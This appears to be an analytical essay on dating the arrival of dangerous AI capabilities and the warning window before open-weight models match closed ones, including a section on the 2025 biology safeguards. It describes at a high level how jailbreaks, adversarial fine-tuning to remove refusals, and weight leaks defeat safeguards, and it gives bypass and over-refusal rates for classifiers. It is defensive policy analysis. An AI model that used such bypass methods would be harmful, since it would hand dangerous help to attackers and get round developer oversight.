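# Dating the arrival of a dangerous AI capability in closed and open-weight models

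## The warning window and the dates that can start and end it

In AI safety, a dangerous capability is a skill that would let an AI model's user do serious harm, such as breaking into the computers that run a power grid or making a pathogen. So far, such skills have tended to appear first in models that companies keep on their own servers, behind several kinds of protection. Some months later, anyone can download a model of similar ability, which lacks most of those protections. Governments and researchers often treat the months in between as warning time. The length of this period depends on which day counts as the capability's arrival, and the people who rely on the delay don't all use the same day.

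### Closed and open-weight models

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file, so everyone else must send requests through a website or programming interface that the developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and modify. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, uses the same definitions in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. For example, Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models without the training data or code, as TIME pointed out in November 2024.

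GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a useful example of how the protections fit together because OpenAI described them at some length. One protection is in the weights. After the model had learned to predict text, OpenAI trained it further, rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and also for answering permitted ones so that it would not refuse everything. OpenAI reported that this made GPT-4 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. Users could still write prompts that got around the training (jailbreaks), and OpenAI advised backing up refusals with monitoring for abuse.

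Monitoring and the remaining protections run on the developer's servers, outside the model itself. Classifiers are separate models that screen requests or answers and block the harmful ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, they also help the company enforce its usage rules. Account monitoring follows a user over time, so it can help detect an attacker who splits a harmful job into requests that each look innocent. It also gives the developer grounds to ban the account. If all of this fails, the developer can withdraw the model.

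Publishing the weights undoes nearly all of these protections. A developer can filter, monitor and ban only where it controls access, and nobody can recall copies that others have already made. Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing. Researchers call this adversarial fine-tuning, a term that also covers training meant to increase a model's dangerous skills. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) write that small teams have the resources to remove safeguards. They also mention a harder-to-undo protection called unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from the weights instead of teaching the model to withhold it.

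A company that runs an open-weight model as a service can add classifiers to it, and Meta released two filters alongside Llama 3.1 for developers to use this way. But whoever downloads the weights decides whether to run the filters, and an attacker has no reason to. Licence terms don't reliably prevent misuse either. Llama's licence forbids military use, but TIME cited a Reuters report that Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had used an old Llama model to develop a military tool.

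### Choosing the two dates

The warning window is the time between the first usable sign of a capability and the day people can use that capability without effective safeguards:

warning window = end date − start date

The warning window is the end date minus the start date, and all the disagreement is about which dates to use. A lag is a narrower quantity, the time between a closed model reaching some measured level and an open-weight model reaching the same level. Most published figures are lags because researchers can calculate them from test scores and release dates. A lag equals the warning window only under two conditions, either of which can fail: the closed model's release must have been the first usable sign, and the safeguards must have stopped working on the day the open-weight model came out.

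The earliest start date that requires a working model is the day the developer's staff begin using it, which outsiders usually learn only afterwards. Disclosure comes when the developer tells a government or the public what the model can do. Others can then plan, though they have to trust the developer's description. Defenders' access begins when the developer lets vetted outsiders use the model. Maintainers of widely used software, for example, can then search their code for flaws with the same tool an attacker would want. General release with safeguards lets anyone test the model, and attackers can start looking for jailbreaks. The window could also start at the first real misuse, which is the most convincing sign but comes too late to help the first victims.

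These dates need not come in that order. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) warn that a developer who does not test rigorously may miss a dangerous capability until after the public has the model. Release then comes before disclosure, and the first misuse may come before either the developer or defenders know of the danger.

The earliest candidate for the end of the window is the day the developer of a future open-weight model first offers it on the developer's own servers. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was released this way in the summer of 2026, with publication of its weights announced for the end of July. Until the weights are published, such a model is in effect closed, and its developer can filter and ban users much as OpenAI does, though it may not choose to. After publication, the developer can no longer do this. Someone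 still has to remove the model's refusals, and the day that happens is another candidate, though for a popular model it is probably not much later.

A stripped model may also be too expensive for most of the people one would worry about. If it needs a rack of data-centre chips, a lone amateur has to wait until similar ability fits on a cheaper machine. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the most capable models in existence within a year or less, according to the summary on its *Open-weight models* page.

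A leak or theft of model weights from a leading developer would also end the window at once, on a date no developer chose and regardless of the usual lag between closed and open-weight models. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta gave an early Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and that the weights were online a week later.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B

GPT-4 is old enough that most of its dates are public. According to its system card, it finished training in August 2022. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe it that month, eventually enlisting more than 50, and released it on 14 March 2023. The open-weight model that caught up was Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. Meta made it available for download on 23 July 2024 and, in *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), called it competitive with GPT-4 and two newer closed models. That was Meta's assessment of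 its own model, but Epoch AI's researchers also found, in the report that TIME covered, that Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 after a lag of about 16 months.

From 14 March 2023 to 23 July 2024 is 16 months and nine days, so Epoch AI was counting from public release. Other start dates give other answers for the same level of ability:

| Start date | When | Months until 23 July 2024 |
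|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 finishes training, and OpenAI starts to recruit outside testers | August 2022 | about 23 |
| Microsoft launches Bing Chat on an early version of GPT-4 | 7 February 2023 | 17.5 |
| OpenAI announces and releases GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | a little over 16 |
| The GPT-4 version that opens the WeirdML series | June 2023 | about 13 |

The last row comes from a second check on the match, using WeirdML, a benchmark of hard coding tasks. According to the analysis *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the Llama model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on this benchmark. The lag appears shorter than Epoch AI's 16 months mostly because the WeirdML series starts with a GPT-4 version from June 2023.

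During the seven months between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, OpenAI's staff used the model for programming, sales and customer support, and the company spent six months on alignment training and adversarial tests. The invited experts could try early versions, but hardly anyone else could prepare because OpenAI had not announced the model. The 23-month figure therefore correctly measures how long the capability existed before an open-weight model had it, but overstates how long the public had been warned. Most of the safety work in those months also went into GPT-4's own refusals and monitoring, which did not protect against a different company's model.

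The choice of closed model can matter even more than the choice of start date. On Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, the model has a score of 128 on an index of general capability, the same as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier, on 13 May 2024. The release of Llama 3.1-405B therefore ended both the 16-month window for a skill that first appeared in GPT-4 and a ten-week window for a skill that first appeared in GPT-4o.

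Llama 3.1 405B closed those windows on a general index, but it may not have closed them for hacking. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, only two points above Llama. On Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition tasks, Epoch AI lists Claude at 18% and Llama at 8%, so the open-weight model had not caught up with Claude in hacking.

July 2024 is also an uncertain end date. Meta wrote that a model of this size "requires significant compute resources and expertise", and it had to store the weights at lower precision to fit the model on a single server. More than 25 partner companies supported the launch, and some rented out the model from the first day, but a company that hosts a model can monitor its use. If the end date is the day an individual could privately and cheaply run a model as capable as GPT-4, the window was longer than any row of the table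 shows. The example is useful mainly for its dates, because the model's abilities were not very dangerous in practice. OpenAI found in testing that GPT-4's hacking skills were not vastly better than those of earlier models.

### Where the idea of preparation time comes from

Pilz and colleagues explained the delay in economic terms in 2023. An investment of *i* dollars produces a model of performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ gives the amount of computing the money buys and *f*ₐ gives the performance that training algorithms get from that computing. Both functions rise over time as hardware and algorithms become more efficient. A fixed budget therefore buys better performance every year (the performance effect), and a fixed level of performance costs less every year (the access effect). If a dangerous skill appears at a particular level of performance, the developer with the largest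 budget reaches it first. Smaller developers follow as the cost falls, but by then the leader has a better model.

Their figures allow a rough calculation of the delay. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. That 200-fold fall in four years means the cost halved about every six months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the same capability about 21 months after the leader, and one with a hundredth about three and a half years after.

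Image classifiers are a poor guide to language models, but a bigger problem with reading a warning window off such a curve is that it describes only developers who train their own models. GPT-4's level of ability reached the public because Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and then gave the model away, not because training had become cheap. Pilz and colleagues saw this possibility and treated published weights as immediate and irreversible diffusion. The end date therefore depends at least as much on a few rich companies' decisions as on the price of computing.

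They called the time before a dangerous capability spreads the "critical period". They wanted governments to use it to get information from the leading developers, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and have the best models build defences against the weaker ones that would follow. They doubted that such defences would work everywhere, because in biology a better model may not find a cure for what a somewhat worse model helped to make. In one passage the critical period starts when a developer discovers the capability, and in another it starts when developers disclose it. For GPT-4, those dates may have been seven months apart.

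A year later, Bernardi and colleagues focused more on how to use the delay than on how long it lasts. They describe harm as a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use does some initial damage, and the damage has wider effects. Refusals, classifiers and restricted access act on the first two links. Adaptation acts on the rest and assumes the capability will spread. In their example of AI-written phishing emails, a company can make its staff's names harder to find, train staff to spot fakes, and plant false documents so that an intruder learns less. They recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, because it gives society more time to adapt.

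The best-known name for the delay, "adaptation buffer", comes from Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, was arguing against the view that catastrophic misuse can only be stopped by permanently keeping dangerous models out of most people's hands. Her reason is the access effect. A government can monitor the frontier because few organisations can afford to be there. It can't monitor a fixed level of ability for long, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid, because the equipment needed keeps shrinking, in her account often from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming laptop within a couple of years. She compares this to nuclear weapons that needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. Writers at the Knight First Amendment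 Institute have since added that even though uranium is a real physical bottleneck, controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner's buffer starts with a clear forecast that a capability is coming, which is earlier than any date in the GPT-4 table, and ends when the capability is widely available. Delaying the open release or forecasting sooner would lengthen the buffer, and she favours both. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens, because an OpenAI document described the company's models as "on the cusp" of giving such help.

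A forecast may not be reliable enough for this purpose. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final training loss (its average error in predicting text) from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing, but said that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and defenders need to know about capabilities. The start date has also changed as others have taken up the idea. The Cognitive Revolution's page for its podcast interview with Helen Toner starts the buffer when someone first demonstrates the capability.

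AISI uses a narrower start for what it calls "preparation time", the window in which cyber defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards. This is the most demanding of the definitions. I think the most practical definition for cyber defence would have to look much like it, since defenders can do little with a model they can't yet use.

 

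The main objection to counting on a delay, however, is that it does nothing by itself. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. They blame gaps in shared understanding, weak institutions and poor international coordination, none of which a longer lag would repair. Recent lags are far shorter than decades. AISI measured four to seven months for cyber skills in 2026, and Epoch AI measured an average of four months for general capability. If a hospital needs two years to replace its old software, either six or sixteen months of warning would leave it exposed, though the longer warning may let it fix the worst parts first.

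Toner concedes much of this. She writes that the buffer may be too short, or that operators of critical infrastructure may find their security practices too hard to overhaul. She also raises a less obvious concern, that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Because the weights would already be public, defenders might get no window at all. She replies that using the available time well is still better than trying to restrict access indefinitely, but this only compares the options and doesn't answer the objection.

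A finished defence can still reach users too late. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws and published the fixes in the source code, but users had not yet received the update.

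## Epoch AI's capability index and how a lag in months is calculated

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months on average. The estimate depends on a scale of general ability and on a rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. With a stricter rule, Epoch AI got six months from the same data.

### From many benchmarks to one score

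A benchmark can't show which of two models is stronger if both score 0% or both score 100%. Models improve so quickly that most benchmarks are useful only briefly, which makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by linking benchmarks through the models that have taken more than one of them. If the same models do well on an old benchmark and badly on a new one, the new one is harder, and a model that has taken only the new one can be placed on the same scale as models that took only the old one. Epoch AI publishes the resulting scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers are co-authors.

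The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and a puzzle benchmark called ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates these two models better, but it is less useful for models far from 145, which nearly all score close to 0% or 100%.

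For the 2025 paper, a program fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It started with every model equally capable and every benchmark equally difficult, then adjusted all three sets of numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and real scores. The units are arbitrary, because adding ten to every *C* and every *D* leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

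An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with another. According to Epoch AI, a five-point gain at the time of the index's launch corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. If that relation still held in 2026, a model eight points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

Ho and colleagues accept that no single number captures a model's abilities. In their data, Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that involved images. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had an ECI of 134.8 in Epoch AI's data of October 2025 and 140.6 in the data of May 2026. The model had been out since July 2025, so the shift came from the measurement. The shift is nearly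 as large as the gap between open and closed models that Epoch AI was trying to measure.

### The calculation for January to May 2026

Epoch AI calculated a lag for each of the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and published the average. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those available by then, and found the latest date on which the overall record holder was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time from that date to the day in question.

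The word "significantly" is needed because every ECI is an estimate, and some estimates are poor. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows how to convert the noise in a benchmark score into uncertainty about ECI: divide the noise by the slope of the benchmark's curve at that score. On WeirdML's curve, an error of five percentage points corresponds to about 2.5 ECI points for a model that scores 50%, but about seven for a model that scores 90%.

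To allow for such errors, Epoch AI used a technique called bootstrapping. It made many alternative datasets by drawing at random from the real benchmark scores, so that some scores appeared more than once and others dropped out, and refitted the whole index to each dataset. Epoch AI treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the refits.

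Epoch AI compared the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 with GPT-5.5 within each refit, which is why it calls the samples paired. The range for Kimi K2.6 in May was 148 to 159, and the range for GPT-5.5 was 155 to 166. These ranges overlap, but the models' order may hardly change between refits, because a refit can move all recent models up or down together. A paired comparison takes this shared movement into account.

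In an invented example of the 5% rule, three closed models hold the record in turn, and on 1 September someone publishes an open-weight model that scores 142.

| Closed model | Release | Score | Refits out of 100 in which the open-weight model is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January | 140 | 80 |
| B | 1 April | 144 | 12 |
| C | 1 July | 150 | 1 |

If the open-weight model must have the higher score, it beats A but not B, so it matches the frontier as it stood until 31 March, and the lag is five months. Under the 5% rule, only C is significantly better, because the open-weight model was ahead of B in 12 refits. The open-weight model then matches the frontier as it stood until 30 June, and the lag is two months, although the scores have not changed.

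Under this rule, poorer evidence can make the measured lag shorter. If testers had run the open-weight model on fewer benchmarks, its score would be less certain, and it might have beaten C in six refits instead of one. It would then count as level with C, and the lag would be zero. The shorter lag is defensible if the question is whether attackers might already have some ability, since a cautious planner would not rule that out on weak evidence. It is harder to defend as an estimate of how long defenders had, because B was ahead in 88 of 100 refits and so was probably the better model.

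In its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI counted the open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. Llama 3.1 405B, which clearly passed GPT-4 with a score of 128, took 16 months.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) has since changed how Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty of its scores. The 5% rule depends directly on that uncertainty, so the May calculation might give a different lag under the new method even if the scores barely changed.

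### Four months, six months and eight points

The average lag was four months under the 5% rule and six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's own score to be strictly higher. The average gap in ability was 8 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, a surprisingly long time if open-weight models are only four months behind. This is partly because the gap in points is simply one score subtracted from another, and no 5% rule reduces it. Six months is therefore the better figure to quote alongside the gap in points.

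Even six months can understate how long a particular skill stays in closed models. Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. Under the strict rule, its lag starts when a closed model first beat that score, which happened no later than 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5. That makes the lag five months or a little more. But GPT-5 had reached 150 in August 2025. If some dangerous skill appears at a score of 150, closed models had it eight and a half months before Kimi K2.6 came out. Epoch AI's method measures how long ago the closed frontier resembled today's open-weight models. When the frontier has not advanced for a while, that is shorter than the time a given skill was available only in closed models.

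### Why other estimates differ

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Open-weight models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level, but the average is low because at other times there was almost no gap. In the summer of 2024, for example, Llama 3.1 405B counted as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

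Epoch AI described its May 2026 estimate of four months as slightly more than the October estimate, but this is weak evidence that the lag grew. Four months is well inside the October estimate's interval, and the methods differ. The October estimate averaged the lag over levels of ability, while the May estimate averaged it over days.

The analysis behind the WeirdML figure for GPT-4 compared models separately on 17 benchmarks instead of using a combined index. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed a threshold to when an open-weight model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such measurements, the analysis estimated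 that open-weight models in 2026 were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see.

The likely reason is that a developer can prepare for a public test. The questions may end up in the training data, by accident or not, or the developer may keep adjusting the model until its score goes up. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its own estimate of four months may be too low, one of which is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Interconnects AI, a newsletter about language models, argues that Chinese labs can keep up wherever someone can build a training environment that mirrors a test in a popular index. An attacker's target is unlikely to resemble a published test question, so the figures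 from private benchmarks are probably the better guide to misuse.

These lag estimates may still be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower their scores. Some of the private benchmarks were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, which could have made closed models look better than they were. The clocks also produce longer lags than Epoch AI's method because they start when a closed model first reaches a level, as with GPT-5 and the score of 150.

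The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found almost the opposite using the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm. On that index, the lag peaked at 9.8 months in December 2024 with DeepSeek-V3, which was only about as good as Claude 3 Opus, then nearly ten months old. The lag later fell to between two and three and a half months. In Epoch AI's data of October 2025, DeepSeek-V3 scored 132, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet but below o1-mini, which was three and a half months old when DeepSeek-V3 came out, so the model's lag was about six months shorter than on the Intelligence Index.

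Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from version to version, so *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the firm's Progress Index for a steadier comparison. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, which is the basis for saying that open-weight models were three months behind at the end of 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, but the shorter lag matters more for misuse because an attacker can download either model.

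The 93-day lag depends on the date of the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model came out. Willison was already using the model through Moonshot's own service on 23 October (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The lag would be 52 days if counted to that date.

Raschka compares scores directly, without a 5% rule, so his three-month lag should be compared with Epoch AI's six-month figure, not its four-month one. The remaining difference arises partly because he used a different index and partly because he measured four weeks after a strong open-weight release, whereas Epoch AI averaged over nearly five months that included long waits between releases. His lags on the day of release also vary, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 175 for Ergo, with Kimi K3 at 95 and DeepSeek-R1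 at 130.

The lag in months can shorten without open-weight models coming closer in ability, because it also depends on how fast the frontier advances. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the frontier gained about one ECI point a month. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162.5 on Epoch AI's revised scale, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 five months later. At that rate of more than two points a month, a three-month lag equals a gap of about seven points, almost as large as the gap in the spring.

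### Models that have no score

The other reason Epoch AI thinks its estimate is too low is that it can score only models with enough public benchmark results. Companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier in private. If a company was using a stronger model internally in May 2026, the real lag was longer.

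Missing open-weight models would bias the estimate in the other direction. The data for the May estimate contain no score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out on 24 April. If it was better than Kimi K2.6, the lag in the last five weeks was shorter than Epoch AI calculated. But a newer model wouldn't necessarily have closed the gap. In October 2025 Epoch AI suspected that its gap looked too large because it had no score yet for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that it expected to beat DeepSeek-R1. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had a score of 140.8, slightly below the 142.2 of the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1.

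### Dangerous skills and safeguards

The ECI measures general ability, and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* states that the ECI's benchmarks include almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index, which showed a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Other skills can also have a lag that differs from the general one. For example, open-weight models were about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

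An average can hide an unusual result on one test, as Interconnects AI warns about evaluation suites in general. A model's overall score could therefore understate or overstate a dangerous skill. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field, so an open-weight model trained mainly for hacking could be dangerous long before it came near the top of the index. Conversely, a model with a high general score may be weaker at a dangerous skill. Maier (2026) says in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's ability to write working exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a security flaw, before publishing the weights.

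The index also does not account for safeguards. Refusal training and classifiers should not block the mathematics and coding problems behind the ECI, so a closed model's score does not measure how hard it would be to get harmful help from it. Suppose that an open-weight model matches a closed one after four months. Attackers have to wait the full four months if the closed model's safeguards hold, but at most a week if someone finds a reliable jailbreak by then. Epoch AI would calculate the same lag in both cases.

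## Biology in 2025: capability thresholds met by adding safeguards

In May 2025, Anthropic released a model that it thought might help an amateur make a biological weapon, and OpenAI did the same in July. Neither company had shown that its model could do this. Both added safeguards and published many of the tests behind their decisions, so outsiders can see how much evidence each had. The date when the warning window in biology opened depends on how much evidence one requires.

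### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy sets capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one must have stronger protections. Until May 2025, all of Anthropic's models had the baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which include refusal training. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses the next threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

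The policy requires Anthropic to apply the stronger protections unless it can show that a model is far enough below the threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed those protections, and that it might remove them later.

Anthropic describes one of the main tests in the model's system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans from the group with only the internet scored 25% on average. The group that also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. A third group, with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42%. Every participant's plan had critical failures.

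In its threat analysis, Anthropic treated a ratio of 2.8 or below as acceptable risk and 5 or above as significant additional risk. Claude Opus 4 was under the lower limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger, which was reasonable with groups this small. Both scores had a margin of 13 percentage points, and at the extremes of those margins the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 6.3.

The trial could clear the model or leave it in doubt, but it could not show that the model was over Anthropic's upper limit. Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative limit, a raw gain of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it means the difference between the two scores, which could be at most 0.75.

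Other tests gave conflicting results. In two long virology tasks, Claude Opus 4 worked alone with software tools. A score below 50% would have placed it below the threshold, and a score above 80% would have counted as crossing it. It scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with Anthropic's limit of 27 and the previous model's 18. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found substantially more risk at some steps towards a weapon, but also found that the model made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

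### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. Under OpenAI's policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this but would apply the High protections as a precaution. Each recent model had improved only slightly on the last, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model past the threshold.

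The test results were mixed here too. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, but even GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%. On questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's other models but worse than the median scientist with a PhD, who scored 42%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but they found mistakes that could delay a semi-experienced user by months.

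An arrival date based on any one of these tests would be close to arbitrary. By May 2024, GPT-4o could beat the average human at virology troubleshooting, but as of July 2025 no model had matched a typical scientist at repairing protocols.

Both companies used a "not ruled out" standard, which counts a capability as present once tests can no longer exclude it. A "demonstrated" standard would require evidence that people with the model do better at the dangerous task. The "not ruled out" standard gives an earlier start date and more false alarms. OpenAI has continued to apply the High protections, to gpt-5-thinking in August 2025 and to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna a year later. The label therefore reflects a series of cautious decisions rather than proof of the danger on a particular date.

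### How the protections work and what they cost

Anthropic's main addition was a set of classifiers that check each request, and each answer while the model is writing it. To train them, Anthropic wrote what it calls a constitution, which lists prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that could be legitimate but also bear on weapons. It then generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models to block the harmful ones. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Customers with a legitimate need, such as some researchers, can apply for an exemption.

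Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the share of test questions for which the classifiers blocked either the request or the answer:

| Test set | Blocked |
|---|---|
| Questions from Anthropic's trial on planning an attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks | 99.7% |
| Jailbreaks that had worked in tests of an early version | 98.3% |
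| Virology Capabilities Test, on laboratory troubleshooting | 72.3% |
| WMDP, a public set of questions related to weapons | 64.6% |

Anthropic did not expect to block everything in the last two sets, because they omit the most dangerous questions. The high figures come mostly from attacks Anthropic already knew, so they are weaker evidence about new ones. To look for new attacks, the company ran a public challenge with an earlier version of the classifiers and eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got answers to all eight, after an estimated average of 50 hours of work.

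A successful jailbreak also tends to make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4. Its score on a science test fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under the other. This difference is concerning because someone may find an attack that reduces capability even less.

Because some attacks will work, Anthropic also tries to find and fix failures. Slower monitoring programs check conversations afterwards, contractors watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and the company pays up to $26,000 to people who report a jailbreak. It can train a new classifier in under an hour, although deploying it may take days. Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known jailbreak covering most weapons questions to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. An attacker who needs one answer could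 wait for such a day, but Anthropic's experts thought a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

OpenAI's system works similarly. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower model checks whether each answer is safe to show. In a set of deliberately difficult cases, the slower model caught 84% of the harmful content, and about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. Staff also review suspicious accounts. When OpenAI sent two days of its testers' traffic through this process, the reviewers banned every active tester. But AISI found seven attacks that worked across many biology questions on early versions of the product, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses behind all seven.

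These protections inconvenience some legitimate users and raise the developer's computing costs. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first published version of Anthropic's classifiers added 23% to computing and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic. By January 2026 a new design refused only 0.05%, though the previous generation in the same comparison had already reduced refusals to 0.073%. The new design cut the extra computing much more sharply, to 3.5% of what the previous generation needed. It uses a detector that needs very little computing to monitor the model's internal activity during every exchange, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. If the previous generation still added 23%, the new design adds less than 1%.

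The refusal rate can be low across all traffic but much higher for biologists. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic retrained its classifiers on variations of recent attacks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.5%, but the classifiers blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a graduate-level biology set, up from 17.9%.

In about 1,700 hours of testing the 2026 system, paid testers found one serious weakness and no attack that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find such attacks on a version without the low-compute detector, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

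These safeguards don't help if someone steals the weights. Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls with ASL-3. For example, two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data make it hard to copy such a large file unnoticed. The controls are mainly meant to stop sophisticated criminals and other non-state groups, so they give less assurance against theft by a government.

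### The missing measurement of the biology lag

Nobody has a good measurement of when an open-weight model reached the capability level that had worried Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

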